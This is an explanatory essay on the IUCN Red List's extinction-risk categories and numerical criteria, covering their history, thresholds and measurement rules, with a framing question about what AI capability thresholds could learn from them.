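# The IUCN Red List Criteria as Trigger Rules for Sparse Data, and What AI Capability Thresholds Could Borrow from Them

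## What the Red List is and why it adopted numerical rules

The IUCN Red List of Threatened Species is a worldwide register that sorts animals, plants and fungi by their risk of extinction. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation organisations, publishes it. The union's Species Survival Commission, a network of specialists, does most of the judging. An expert who applies the Red List's rules to a species is called an *assessor*. *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, a 2026 review by Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, nearly all of them members of the commission, describes a communal effort by thousands of scientists, largely unpaid, supported by a small and overstretched central office.

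In October 2025 the list included 172,620 species, 48,646 of them threatened, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026) puts the total at 175,909 by July 2026, and GDA's *Actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500 las especies* (2026) puts the number threatened at more than 49,500. Trees alone passed 50,000 species in December, according to Botanic Gardens Conservation International's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026). Plants make up about 45 percent of the list and vertebrates 38 percent, while insects and fungi make up only a small share.

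In the 2025 totals, 28 percent of assessed species are threatened. This percentage can't be applied to all the world's species, because assessors tend to start with the groups they are already worried about. In the late 1990s, when they had assessed every known mammal and bird, they classed 23 percent of the mammals and 11 percent of the birds as threatened. They also classed 59 percent of about 10,000 tree species as threatened, but that sample was skewed towards species in trouble.

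Governments, companies and donors use the results. More than 100 countries have published national lists, often using IUCN's criteria. Parties to the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), the treaty that restricts trade in listed wildlife, draw on Red List data when they propose adding or removing a species. Companies use the data to report on the harm they do to nature, and some funds use them to decide where their money goes.

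### The nine categories

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extinct (EX) | Beyond reasonable doubt, no individual is left alive anywhere |
| Extinct in the Wild (EW) | The only known survivors are captive or cultivated, or belong to populations established far from where the species used to live |
| Critically Endangered (CR) | Extremely high risk of extinction in the wild |
| Endangered (EN) | Very high risk |
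| Vulnerable (VU) | High risk |
| Near Threatened (NT) | Close to qualifying as Vulnerable |
| Least Concern (LC) | Little concern about extinction in the near future |
| Data Deficient (DD) | Assessors have examined the species but have too little information to estimate its extinction risk |
| Not Evaluated (NE) | Nobody has yet applied the criteria |

On the Red List, "threatened" covers only the categories Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered, so a species that survives only in zoos is not formally threatened. Anything that qualifies as Critically Endangered also qualifies as Endangered and Vulnerable.

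Species move to both higher-risk and lower-risk categories. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, was extinct in the wild in the 1970s. After decades of captive breeding and release, more than 1,200 mature individuals (animals capable of reproduction) live in the wild. In December 2026, IUCN moved the species from Vulnerable to Near Threatened (Nitnaware, *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*).

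### What was wrong with the older lists

IUCN began listing species by extinction risk in the early 1960s. By the 1980s the lists had grown into thoroughly documented volumes called the Red Data Books. The name "IUCN Red List" dates from 1986. The categories had verbal definitions, and experts decided which one fitted each species. Two specialists could disagree about the same animal and have no agreed way to settle who was right. *Classifying threatened species*, a 1994 article, complained that nobody had developed the lists systematically and that the criteria for judging extinction risk were subjective.

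Extinction, for example, was once judged by how much time had passed since anyone last saw the species, which depends on how hard people have looked as well as on whether any individuals are left. The later definition depends on whether people have searched in the right places at the right times. A species can therefore count as extinct soon after the last sighting if the searches were good, but stay off the extinct list for decades if they were not.

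Loose definitions did limited harm while the lists served mainly to raise awareness. But planners and policymakers increasingly used the lists during the 1980s, and *Quantification of extinction risk*, by Mace, Collar and colleagues, traces the demand for numerical criteria to that growing use. Participants in a 1984 symposium discussed several options but produced no single proposal. In 1987, according to Akçakaya and colleagues, the commission's steering committee asked Georgina Mace, a biologist then at the Zoological Society of London and the National Zoo Federation, to lead the development of a new system. IUCN's own papers from the period put the start of this work at 1988 or 1989.

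According to IUCN (1994), the new system should lead different people to the same result, give them clear guidance on how to weigh the factors that affect extinction risk, allow comparison between very different kinds of organism, and let readers of the list see why a species was placed in its category. *Background to IUCN's system for classifying threatened species* (CITES, 2000), which IUCN wrote for two of the treaty's committees, adds that it should be hard to classify a species, as threatened or as safe, without good evidence.

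### Species that nobody has counted

The main difficulty in meeting that last requirement is that nobody has ever counted the population of most species, and nobody is going to soon. Even the sei whale, one of the largest animals alive, is hard to study and keeps to deep offshore water. When IUCN moved it from Endangered to Vulnerable in December 2026, it relied on an estimate that numbers had risen from around 15,000 mature individuals in the mid-1970s to around 45,000, and that the population might still be 50 to 70 percent below its 1956 level.

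Waiting for better numbers is risky because some declines speed up. IUCN described the worst pattern to CITES: a species provides a valuable good, the good's price rises as the species gets rarer, the higher price brings more hunters, and the species quickly passes from apparently safe through all three threatened categories. Populations of African elephants and black rhinoceroses have followed roughly this course, though their losses slowed once few animals remained. Other threats, such as a new disease or an invasive competitor, are close to irreversible once they arrive. A little more surveying doesn't settle the matter either, because with only a few surveys over a few years, biologists can easily miss a real decline or find one that is not there.

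When species are listed early, on little evidence, some will turn out to have been in no danger, and some attention will be wasted on them. IUCN openly accepted this because it wanted a precautionary system. But it required very strong evidence to list a species as Extinct, because once people believe a species is gone, they stop paying to protect its habitat and stop looking for it. Listing a surviving species as Extinct can therefore help cause its extinction.

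IUCN compares the Red List criteria to triage in a hospital emergency department, where staff pick out the patients who need attention at once and leave the diagnosis to specialists. The criteria likewise test for *symptoms* of approaching extinction, such as a rapidly shrinking population or a very small range. A species needs to meet only one of the five criteria to be listed, and the assessor need not know why it is declining. IUCN also told assessors not to hold back for lack of good data. They could estimate, infer and project, provided they could reasonably support the result and recorded the basis for it.

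IUCN's own specialist group on cats rejected the numerical rules because it was reluctant to use population estimates, and other critics dismissed them as elaborate guesswork. Both complaints have some merit, and the early rules gave little guidance on how to make a good estimate. Still, the realistic alternative was the older kind of expert judgement, not a proper count. That judgement involved just as much guessing, and nobody else could see the guesses.

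### From first proposal to settled rules, 1991 to 2001

Mace and the population biologist Russell Lande published the first proposal in 1991. They defined three categories by the probability of extinction within a stated time, and offered simpler criteria, based on population size, fragmentation and decline, that roughly matched those probabilities. They said their numbers suited mainly vertebrates and that other groups would need something similar. They meant the proposal for discussion, but conservation workshops immediately started using it to classify animals.

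At a meeting in November 1992, specialists drafted separate criteria for higher vertebrates, lower vertebrates, invertebrates and plants. A drafting group of eight then found so much overlap that it merged the four sets into one. The merged draft went to all of the commission's roughly 7,000 members in June 1993. By the end of August, more than 70 letters had come back, with trial results for over 500 species, from mosses and orchids to crocodiles and wild sheep. By then several drafts were circulating, each already in use for some group of species, so IUCN introduced version numbers to tell them apart.

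Much of the argument concerned species that are rare but stable. Many plants and animals have always been rare and persist well that way, but a single fire or new predator could wipe out such a species. Early drafts had a separate category for them, "Susceptible". The drafters eventually dropped it because a broad category for rarity would have filled the list with species very unlikely to disappear within any period that matters to conservation. Instead, they let the most restricted of these species qualify as Vulnerable under a narrow rule.

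The drafters also changed the role of extinction probability. In the 1991 proposal it defined the categories, but in the final version it is only one of the five criteria, because it would have been very hard to show that the other four matched the stated probabilities. An "Endangered" listing therefore does not mean that anyone has verified a particular chance of extinction for that species. Theory and field trials guided the choice of thresholds, but the exact numbers are conventions. IUCN acknowledged that they were set at levels that people generally judged appropriate after wide consultation, "even if no formal justification for these values exists".

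The numerical rules opened the system to inspection. A critic of a listing can now say which figure is wrong and why. IUCN noticed, with some discomfort, that numerical listings were more likely to be challenged and harder to defend than the old verbal ones. That seems a worthwhile trade-off, because the old listings were too vague for anyone to show that they were mistaken.

The IUCN Council adopted the rules in November 1994. Ornithologists applied them to all the world's birds that year, and the 1996 Red List of Threatened Animals extended them to every known mammal and many other animals. It covered more than 15,000 species in all and listed 5,205 as threatened.

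Also in 1996, at IUCN's World Conservation Congress, delegates questioned whether the system worked for commercially exploited marine species. The problem is that the criterion for rapid decline has no upper limit on population size. The drafters left out a limit on purpose, because with one an abundant species could lose most of its numbers before anyone could list it. But fishery managers deliberately reduce a stock to the size at which it is most productive, then try to hold it there. During that reduction, an abundant and well-managed fish can look exactly like a species heading for collapse. Matsuda and colleagues raised this problem in the late 1990s with the southern bluefin tuna, for which the decline criterion and a calculated probability of extinction led to very different conclusions about its risk.

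IUCN's reply, as it later told CITES, was that such false listings would be temporary, because a species no longer meets the criterion once its decline slows. A threshold high enough to spare every managed stock would also miss populations whose decline was about to accelerate. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on managers stopping the decline, and whether they will is often in dispute. A species wrongly listed for ten years also causes real problems for the people who fish it.

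The dispute led to a full review, and IUCN adopted revised criteria in 2000 and published them in 2001. They include a more lenient test for declines whose causes are understood, reversible and already over. The revision also replaced the Lower Risk category with Near Threatened and Least Concern, giving the nine categories in use today. The categories, criteria and thresholds have not changed since, and IUCN has put its refinements into the accompanying guidelines. Akçakaya and colleagues argue against changing the thresholds because doing so could make today's categories impossible to compare with earlier ones and would disrupt the national systems built on them.

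### The question for AI

Each Red List criterion is part of a *trigger rule*, a rule written in advance that specifies which finding leads to which consequence. AI developers and some regulators have begun to write trigger rules too. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model, such as the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, at which stated safeguards or limits must apply. A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, such as a benchmark (a standard set of tasks), an expert's probing or a trial with human users. A *safety framework* is the document in which a developer publishes its capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them.

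Like Mace's drafters, the people who write these thresholds have few direct measurements of the harm they fear, and they cannot wait for a disaster to supply better ones. They need thresholds low enough to bring in safeguards in time but high enough to avoid burdening harmless models. IUCN responded to its version of this problem by writing several alternative tests, setting fixed definitions, and deciding beforehand what an assessor should do when data are poor or missing. Can developers and regulators build AI thresholds in the same way?

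## Five criteria, any one of which is enough

The Red List has five criteria, lettered A to E, each with its own numerical thresholds, and a species that meets any one criterion counts as threatened. This basic structure is the feature an AI developer could most easily copy. The table below gives the thresholds from the official text, IUCN (2012).

The criteria use several technical terms. *Extent of occurrence* (EOO) is the area of the smallest convex polygon around all the places where a species occurs. *Area of occupancy* (AOO) is the total area of the grid cells it occupies. A *location* is an area in which a single threatening event, such as an oil spill, could rapidly affect every individual of the species present. A *subpopulation* is a group that exchanges almost no individuals with other groups, typically one successful migrant a year or fewer. *Generation length* is the average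 age of the parents of current newborns.

| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fall in mature individuals over 10 years or 3 generations | | | |
| A1: past fall, with causes reversible, understood and over | ≥ 50% | ≥ 70% | ≥ 90% |
| A2: past fall, with causes possibly continuing, not understood or irreversible | ≥ 30% | ≥ 50% | ≥ 80% |
| A3: future fall | ≥ 30% | ≥ 50% | ≥ 80% |
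| A4: fall over a period covering past and future, with causes as in A2 | ≥ 30% | ≥ 50% | ≥ 80% |
| B. Small range: B1 (EOO) | < 20,000 km² | < 5,000 km² | < 100 km² |
| or B2 (AOO) | < 2,000 km² | < 500 km² | < 10 km² |
| and at least two of (a) to (c): | | | |
| (a) severely fragmented, or number of locations | ≤ 10 | ≤ 5 | 1 |
| (b) continuing decline in range, habitat, locations, subpopulations or mature individuals | any | any | any |
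| (c) extreme fluctuations (typically more than tenfold) in range, locations, subpopulations or mature individuals | any | any | any |
| C. Small and declining population: mature individuals | < 10,000 | < 2,500 | < 250 |
| and either C1: continuing decline of at least | 10% in 10 years or 3 generations | 20% in 5 years or 2 generations | 25% in 3 years or 1 generation |
| or C2: any continuing decline, plus at least one of: | | | |
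| (a)(i) mature individuals in the largest subpopulation | ≤ 1,000 | ≤ 250 | ≤ 50 |
| (a)(ii) share of mature individuals in one subpopulation | 100% | ≥ 95% | ≥ 90% |
| (b) extreme fluctuations in mature individuals | any | any | any |
| D. Very small population: mature individuals | < 1,000 (D1) | < 250 | < 50 |
| D2: very restricted range, with a plausible threat that could soon make the species Critically Endangered or Extinct | typically AOO < 20 km² or ≤ 5 locations | does not apply | does not apply |
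| E. Calculated probability of extinction in the wild | ≥ 10% in 100 years | ≥ 20% in 20 years or 5 generations | ≥ 50% in 10 years or 3 generations |

Where the table gives both years and generations, the longer period applies. Periods that run into the future stop at 100 years.

### What each criterion measures

Criterion A covers rapid decline, however large the remaining population. Assessors measure the decline over a period scaled to generation length, because a slow breeder suffers more from the same yearly loss and takes longer to recover. A short-lived species reaches the Endangered threshold of 50 percent in ten years if it loses about 6.7 percent of its population every year. For a species with a generation length of 20 years, the period is 60 years, and a steady loss of a little over 1 percent a year is enough.

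Assessors can apply criterion A without a population count. They can use an index such as sightings or catch per day of fishing, or judge the decline from habitat loss, hunting, disease or invading species. They have to be careful with habitat loss, because a species can lose half its habitat but much less than half its numbers if the poorest land at the edges goes first.

The category also depends on the causes of the decline. A fish species that has lost 60 percent of its numbers is Vulnerable under A1, which applies only if the causes are reversible, understood and over. If any of those conditions isn't met, A2 applies and the species is Endangered.

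The thresholds for A look low because real declines can take a growing share of a population each year. IUCN's background paper for CITES describes populations that lose a constant number of individuals each year, perhaps to a fixed number of hunters. A population of a million that loses 35,000 animals a year is down 35 percent after ten years, which makes it Vulnerable. It loses 54 percent of the remainder over the next ten years, which makes it Endangered, and disappears within the ten years after that.

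Criterion A has a weakness when a population loses a constant share of its numbers. Suppose a small mammal lives in a single population of a million and declines by 40 percent every ten years. Under A it stays Vulnerable from the start until it is extinct, because the rate never changes, so other criteria have to move it into a higher category. It becomes Endangered under C after about 117 years, when fewer than 2,500 animals are left, and Critically Endangered after about 162 years, when there are fewer than 250.

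Criterion B began with the plant specialists at one of the 1992 workshops, who wanted a way to list species that nobody can count but that live in a small area or in remnants of a disappearing habitat. People can clear a small area quickly, even when it still holds plenty of individuals. The drafters did not intend range as a substitute for population size, and it is a poor one. Many species that qualify under B could never qualify on numbers. Individuals of some marine mammal species roam so widely that the species will never qualify under B, however few survive.

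The two measures of range have different uses. *Clarifying misconceptions of extinction risk assessment with the IUCN Red List* (Collen, Dulvy and colleagues, 2016) explains that EOO measures how widely the risk to a species is spread. If the polygon is large, one fire or storm is unlikely to reach every individual. EOO is not meant to be an accurate map of where the species lives, so it can include a lot of unoccupied land, which AOO leaves out.

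To qualify under criterion B, a species must have a small range and also meet two of the three further conditions in the table. The drafters made these conditions hard to meet, again to keep species that are rare but not threatened off the list.

Criterion C covers populations that are both small and shrinking. It has more theory behind it than B. In a paper for CITES, IUCN estimated that a species needs an effective population of at least 50 to keep its genetic variability over hundreds of years. The effective population is a theoretical breeding population, usually only 10 to 20 percent of the actual number, so a species needs at least 250 to 500 individuals. The Critically Endangered limit of 250 is at the bottom of that range. IUCN treated such figures as rough guides because the quantities behind them are hard to estimate.

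The further conditions in C are easier to meet than those in B because a low count is already direct evidence of danger. But a low count and some decline are not enough, because otherwise a species with 9,000 mature individuals and a barely noticeable decline would be Vulnerable.

Criterion D covers populations so small that they are in danger even without any decline. A population of only a few dozen animals can die out by chance, for example if several breeders die in one winter or nearly all the young are male. Such chance events rarely matter above about 100 individuals. The drafters set the limits for Endangered and Vulnerable higher than that because some species' mating systems and behaviour make their effects worse.

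D2, which replaced the old "Susceptible" category, is a narrow rule for restricted but stable species. Assessors have sometimes misused it by applying only the figures of 20 km² or five locations and ignoring the requirement for a plausible threat. IUCN suspected that summary tables contributed to the misuse, because they tended to include only the figures.

Criterion E uses the probability of extinction itself. If that probability is the same every year, the threshold for Critically Endangered is equivalent to about 6.7 percent a year for a species with short generations. The Endangered threshold is about 1.1 percent a year and the Vulnerable one about 0.1 percent.

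The usual method for E is a *population viability analysis*, a computer model that projects births, deaths and chance events into the future, but a much simpler calculation can be enough. IUCN gives the example of a species that lives in only one forest and cannot move elsewhere, where loggers have bought the right to clear everything within 20 years. That species is Endangered under E even if no one knows how many individuals there are.

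### How the results combine

For each criterion that the data allow, the assessor works out which category the species reaches. The species then goes into the highest of them:

category = most severe of (A, B, C, D, E)

A criterion that the species does not meet, or that nobody can apply, does not lower the result. Within a criterion, the conditions combine. For B, the rule is:

(EOO below the limit *or* AOO below the limit) *and* at least two of (a), (b), (c)

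A species must meet all the conditions at the level of the category in question. A species with an EOO of 80 km², four locations and a continuing decline can be listed as Endangered under B1, but its location count and decline cannot qualify it as Critically Endangered, because that category requires a single location.

Assessors record the criteria along with the category. "Vulnerable C2a(ii)" means the species has fewer than 10,000 mature individuals, all in one subpopulation, and their number is declining. The listing shows only the criteria met at the highest category, but the IUCN (2024) guidelines encourage assessors to document the others as well because recovery planners need them.

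A species needs to meet only one of the five criteria, so the same set can be used for a whale, a moss and a beetle, despite a common complaint that it cannot suit all three. IUCN's paper for CITES describes the criteria as independent filters, so it makes no difference if a species could never meet the others. Collen and colleagues also reject separate thresholds for each group, because nobody could then compare an Endangered fish with an Endangered bird. Releasing huge numbers of eggs does not consistently protect marine fish from extinction, though some people wanted easier treatment for fish that do so.

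An assessor must list a species as threatened if it meets any criterion, even if they think that criterion is irrelevant to the species. If it meets none of the criteria they could test, they still have to judge whether those tests were enough to call it safe.

#### Why symptoms and not causes

The criteria test for symptoms mainly because causes are harder to establish. Biologists can often see that a frog species is vanishing years before they know why. Threats also interact with a species' way of life, and the drafters found it impossible to reduce those interactions to a simple rule. A rule based on symptoms works even for threats nobody has thought of yet, provided they eventually reduce numbers or range.

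That "eventually" is a limitation, but the criteria do not rely on symptoms alone. Akçakaya and colleagues point out that assessors also need information about threats to project future declines, to choose between A1 and A2, and to decide what counts as a location. Two assessors with identical maps can count different numbers of locations if one thinks the main threat is fire and the other thinks it is disease.

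#### Why the most severe result and not an average

Critics have proposed averaging the results across criteria, or ignoring the criteria with the weakest data. A frog species might lose 85 percent of its numbers in ten years and still have 200,000 adults spread over half a continent. It would be Critically Endangered under A but would not qualify under B, C or D. Averaging would put it in a much lower category, even though its large range would do nothing to stop the decline.

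Collen and colleagues defend the most-severe rule as the more precautionary choice when information is limited. Another argument against averaging the criteria is that the result would depend on which ones the assessor happened to have data for. A wide-ranging marine mammal could never qualify as threatened under criterion B, which covers geographic range, yet including its low-risk score there would make it look safer. However, the most-severe rule gives well-studied species more chances to be listed, because each new kind of data can raise the category but can lower it only by correcting an earlier estimate.

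#### Why A to D are meant to be more precautionary than E

Species seldom qualify under E, even when they qualify under other criteria. IUCN offers three possible reasons. E requires more data and analysis than are available for most species. A to D together also give a species more chances to qualify than E alone, even if all five criteria represent the same risk on average. And the thresholds in A to D may correspond to a lower actual risk of extinction than those in E.

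IUCN thinks lower thresholds would be justified for A to D. An assessor with data for only one or two of these criteria sees a small part of the species' situation and can easily miss a species that should be listed. A proper analysis under E includes everything known about the population, so it needs less of a margin. But the evidence that A to D are more precautionary is mixed, and IUCN itself says some studies suggest they may not be, particularly when data are limited.

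E can also underestimate extinction risk, and assessors trust it least of the five criteria when data are poor, even though it is the most detailed. When modellers lack data, they tend to fill in favourable values, and a plausible change to one value, such as the frequency of catastrophes, can move a species into a different category. IUCN therefore advised CITES that E was better suited to simple, explicit models than to elaborate ones.

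### A shrub that nobody has counted

An invented example shows how the rules work without a population count. A shrub grows in four patches of mountain forest, and botanists know it only from specimens and a few field visits. The polygon around the records covers 1,800 km². The records fall in 22 grid cells of 2 × 2 km, which gives an AOO of 88 km². Logging is the main threat, and a different company holds the rights to each patch, so the assessor counts four locations. The shrub's generation length is ten years. Satellite images show that the forest has shrunk by 25 percent in the past 30 years and is still shrinking.

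Under A, the assessor might suspect that the shrub has declined by about as much as its forest, but 25 percent over three generations is below the Vulnerable threshold of 30 percent. C and D1 require a population estimate, which does not exist, and nobody has built a model for E. The shrub could qualify as Vulnerable under D2, because it has no more than five locations and logging could plausibly destroy them soon.

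The shrub qualifies for a higher category under criterion B. Its EOO is below 5,000 km² and its AOO is below 500 km², the limits for Endangered. It has no more than five locations, which satisfies (a), and its habitat is in continuing decline, which satisfies (b). The assessor lists it as Endangered B1ab(iii)+2ab(iii), where "iii" stands for the decline in habitat.

If the companies had divided the forest into seven concessions and the assessor had counted seven locations, the shrub would be only Vulnerable under B, even with the same range and forest loss. If the logging stopped permanently and the habitat stabilised, the shrub would show only one of the two required signs and would no longer meet B at all.

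### Which criteria assessors use

Akçakaya and colleagues report that B is the most widely used criterion and that its share is rising. That fits how the list has grown, because much of the growth has been in plants, and botanists more often have records of where plants were found than counts of individuals. *The use and misuse of herbarium specimens in evaluating plant extinction risks* reports that, among the threatened species in the plant assessments it examined, 78 percent were listed under B, 31 percent under D, and 6 percent each under A and C. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a species can meet several criteria.

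For mammals and birds, IUCN's paper for CITES counted how often each criterion supported a threatened listing in 1996, and how often it was the only one:

| Criterion | Mammals, all uses | Mammals, used alone | Birds, all uses | Birds, used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 434 | 308 | 408 | 62 |
| B | 526 | 421 | 335 | 45 |
| C | 189 | 92 | 769 | 201 |
| D | 150 | 90 | 482 | 216 |
| E | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

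These figures come from the 1994 version of the criteria, but they show how many species met only one criterion. The "used alone" column adds up to 911 of the roughly 1,100 threatened mammals. If the rules had required two criteria, about five in six threatened mammals and nearly half of threatened birds would not have been listed as threatened.

The difference between the two groups comes partly from the data available. Many of the mammals are rodents, whose ranges biologists know better than their numbers, while ornithologists more often have estimates of population size. The letter in a listing therefore depends on what people could measure as well as on what is wrong with the species.

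Satellites now supply land-cover data for the whole planet, and these data can inform criteria A2, B1, B2, C1, D1 and D2. According to *Applying habitat and population‐density models to land‐cover time series*, those criteria account for the classification of 68 percent of threatened birds and 84 percent of threatened mammals. Land-cover data alone cannot settle all those listings, but they make it possible to check many of them without another expedition.

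### What an any-one-is-enough rule costs

Each extra criterion makes it more likely that a species in danger will be noticed, but also that a safe species will be listed by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five criteria wrongly flags 5 percent of safe species and misses 50 percent of species in danger, and that their errors are independent.

A safe species stays off the list only if it meets none of the five criteria, which has probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so the overall false-alarm rate is about 23 percent. A species in danger is missed only if it meets none of them, which has probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

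If the five criteria always err on the same species, using all five still flags 5 percent of safe species and misses 50 percent of endangered ones, just as using one does. The table compares these results with those of stricter rules.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five, independent errors | 23% | 3% |
| Any one of five, errors always together | 5% | 50% |
| At least three of five, independent errors | 0.1% | 50% |
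| All five, independent errors | almost none | 97% |

At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 species are in danger, a single criterion would catch 50 of them and wrongly list 45 others. Five independent criteria would catch 97 and wrongly list about 204, so two-thirds of the list would be mistakes. The four extra criteria would add 47 correct listings and 159 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a species does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as listing one wrongly. IUCN clearly thinks it does, though the answer is less obvious for a commercially valuable fish.

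The real criteria partly overlap. A single faulty map of forest loss can produce a false decline under A and false evidence under B. All five will probably miss a threatened species in a region that no biologist visits. Many mammals are listed under only one criterion, which suggests that the criteria do not simply duplicate one another, although in many cases the assessor may have had data for only one.

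Missing data also reduce the benefit. With only two usable criteria and the same error rates, the miss rate is 25 percent. To bring it back down to 3 percent, each of the two would have to miss no more than about 18 percent of species in danger, which requires lower thresholds. This is the statistical case for making A to D precautionary, although lower thresholds again produce more false alarms.

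The drafters could limit false alarms by making each criterion harder to meet. To keep the overall rate at 5 percent with five independent criteria, each would have to wrongly flag only about 1 percent of safe species. The "two of three" condition in B makes that criterion harder to meet. The same arithmetic applies to any set of triggers where meeting one is enough, including AI capability evaluations. The overall false alarm rate depends as much on whether the tests wrongly flag the same cases as on how many tests there are.

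### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

IUCN admitted from the start that it had no formal justification for the exact values of its thresholds, such as the 50 percent decline that makes a species Endangered. But in its guidelines it rejects the word "arbitrary". Extinction risk is continuous, so any division into categories has to be subjective. The only grounds for choosing one boundary over another are practical, and IUCN gives two kinds.

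One is that the resulting list should be useful. If nearly every species were Critically Endangered, or almost none were, conservationists would learn very little from the category. In groups that assessors have covered completely or sampled at random, the share of species in each threatened category is neither very small nor very large.

The other is what people can measure. The highest threshold in A is 90 percent because, if it were much closer to 100, a species might die out before anyone could list it as Critically Endangered. The lowest was 20 percent in the 1994 rules, but IUCN raised it to 30 in the revision because smaller declines are too easy to confuse with ordinary fluctuations. IUCN spaced the remaining values roughly evenly between the highest and lowest. Similarly, lower limits for AOO would have required a finer grid than most species' records can support.

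The argument from measurement gives a good reason for where the scale for A starts and ends, but spacing the thresholds evenly between those points is a convention. The argument from usefulness is weaker, because many other sets of thresholds would also produce categories of reasonable size, as would assigning species at random. A reasonable category size therefore does not show that species in the higher categories are in greater danger.

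Criterion B is the most open to the charge. C and D have some support from population theory, but no comparable theory links area to risk, since 500 km² may hold a few dozen individuals or many millions. IUCN told CITES that specialists arrived at the area limits largely by trial and error, testing them on species they knew. In 1998 Keith argued that the limits were too generous and led to the listing of too many plants. IUCN replied that some of this criticism came from applying global rules to small regions, where every local species has a small range. It also thought it reasonable to list all the species of a restricted habitat if the habitat was clearly under threat. That is a fair defence of listing them, but it does not explain why the limit for Endangered is 5,000 km² rather than 3,000.

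Akçakaya and colleagues say that anyone proposing a new threshold should show that it has both a causal and a statistical link to the probability of extinction, and should weigh false alarms against misses. IUCN adopted the existing thresholds without requiring such a test. The higher standard for new thresholds helps keep old and new listings comparable, but it also protects the existing thresholds whether or not they are the best ones.

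The thresholds are partly arbitrary. A species that has lost 49 percent of its population is not noticeably safer than one that has lost 51 percent. This does little harm as long as the thresholds are public, fixed in advance and the same for every species, because an assessor then cannot adjust them to suit a favourite animal or an influential industry. Inconsistency between the criteria is a more serious problem. IUCN set the thresholds for each criterion separately and aimed only for broad consistency, so a plant that is Endangered because of its small range and a fish that is Endangered because of its decline may face quite different risks.

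## How each quantity must be measured and what counts as evidence

Two biologists can get very different areas from the same records, so a limit of 500 km² is only useful with a set method for measuring the area. Assessors may therefore compare each Red List threshold only with a number they obtained by its prescribed procedure. IUCN says most mistakes with the criteria come from neglecting the definitions of the measured quantities, and it devotes nearly 40 pages of its guidelines to these definitions. AI thresholds raise the same problem, since a model's score on a test depends on how many attempts it gets and which tools it may use.

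### Area of occupancy depends on the grid

AOO is the total area of the occupied grid cells, so it depends on the size of the cells. If all the records of a snail fall in two adjacent 2 × 2 km cells, its AOO is 8 km², below the Critically Endangered limit of 10 km². On a 4 × 4 km grid where one cell contains all the same records, its AOO is 16 km², which is within the limit for Endangered but not Critically Endangered.

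With cells of 3.2 × 3.2 km or larger, no species could meet the Critically Endangered limit, because a single occupied cell covers at least 10.24 km². Very fine cells put too many species into the higher categories. IUCN therefore requires the 2 × 2 km grid for every species. On that grid, a species can occupy at most two cells to meet the limit for Critically Endangered, 124 for Endangered and 499 for Vulnerable.

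A finer map shows more accurately where the snail lives, but it can't be used for AOO because AOO measures how well a species' spread protects it from local threats. A species in many patches will probably survive a fire or a new mine that destroys one of them, and the AOO limits suit threats that affect areas of roughly 10 to 2,000 km². In *Scaling range sizes to threats for robust predictions of risks to biodiversity*, Keith, Akçakaya and Murray (2018) noted that the right scale was still untested and contentious after decades of use. IUCN cites their study for the finding that the best grid size for predicting extinction depends more on the size of the threats than on the shape of the species' distribution. This is a good argument for using one common grid, but a weaker one for setting the cell width at exactly 2 km.

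Without the grid, a fish that lived along the whole length of a stream two metres wide and 1,000 km long would meet the area limit for Critically Endangered, because the stream's surface is only 2 km². If the stream ran straight along the grid, it would cross 500 cells with a total area of 2,000 km², which is too large even for Vulnerable.

Sometimes the only available figure comes from another grid and the original map is lost. For such cases IUCN provides a correction:

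C = log(AOO₂ / AOO₁) / log(G₂ / G₁)

AOO at the standard scale = AOO₁ × 10^(C × log(4 / G₁))

AOO₁ and AOO₂ are the areas measured on a finer and a coarser grid, and G₁ and G₂ are the areas of one cell in each grid, in km². The 4 is the area of a standard cell. C is 0 if the species fills every small cell within the large cells it occupies, and 1 if it occupies only one small cell in each large one.

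In IUCN's worked example, a species has an AOO of 10 km² on a 1 × 1 km grid and 48 km² on a 4 × 4 km grid. This gives a C of 0.566 and a corrected AOO of 22 km², close to the 24 km² from a direct count. The method is much less reliable when only coarse maps are available. Using the 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 km grids, it gives 36 km², 50% above the direct count. If an assessor has only one occupied cell of 10 × 10 km, the corrected AOO could be anywhere from 4 to 100 km², depending on C. C would be near 0 for a camel that roams across a uniform desert and near 1 for a seabird that nests only on certain cliffs.

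### Extent of occurrence and a common mix-up

The official criteria let assessors exclude large gaps of unsuitable land or water from the extent of occurrence (EOO) polygon, but the guidelines strongly discourage this under criterion B1, because outlying populations spread the risk. For a species that lives only around the shore of a lake, the polygon therefore includes the lake. Collen and colleagues reported in 2016 that more consistent measurement of EOO was moving hundreds of bird, mammal and amphibian species to lower-risk categories, even though the species were no safer than before.

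The polygon works badly for measuring change, because the range can appear to have collapsed if a second survey misses one remote record. IUCN recommends the *α-hull* for this purpose instead. The assessor joins neighbouring records into triangles, deletes every line much longer than the average (twice the average is a common starting cut-off) and adds up the areas of the remaining triangles. Both surveys have to use the same cut-off distance.

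The limits for EOO are ten times those for AOO, so mixing up the two has large effects. In 2016 Ocampo-Peñuela and colleagues mapped the remaining habitat of several hundred forest birds, compared its area with the EOO limits and concluded that 210 species belonged in a higher category. IUCN committees and BirdLife International objected in *A response to Ocampo-Peñuela et al. (2016); Science Advances* that habitat area should be compared with the AOO limits. They likened the study to changing how a stock index is calculated, getting a lower number and announcing that everyone is poorer. The researchers had acknowledged that their measure fell between EOO and AOO, and considered the EOO limits the conservative choice. The objection still holds because a measure that produces smaller areas will put more species below a fixed limit, but it does not prove that the existing categories were right.

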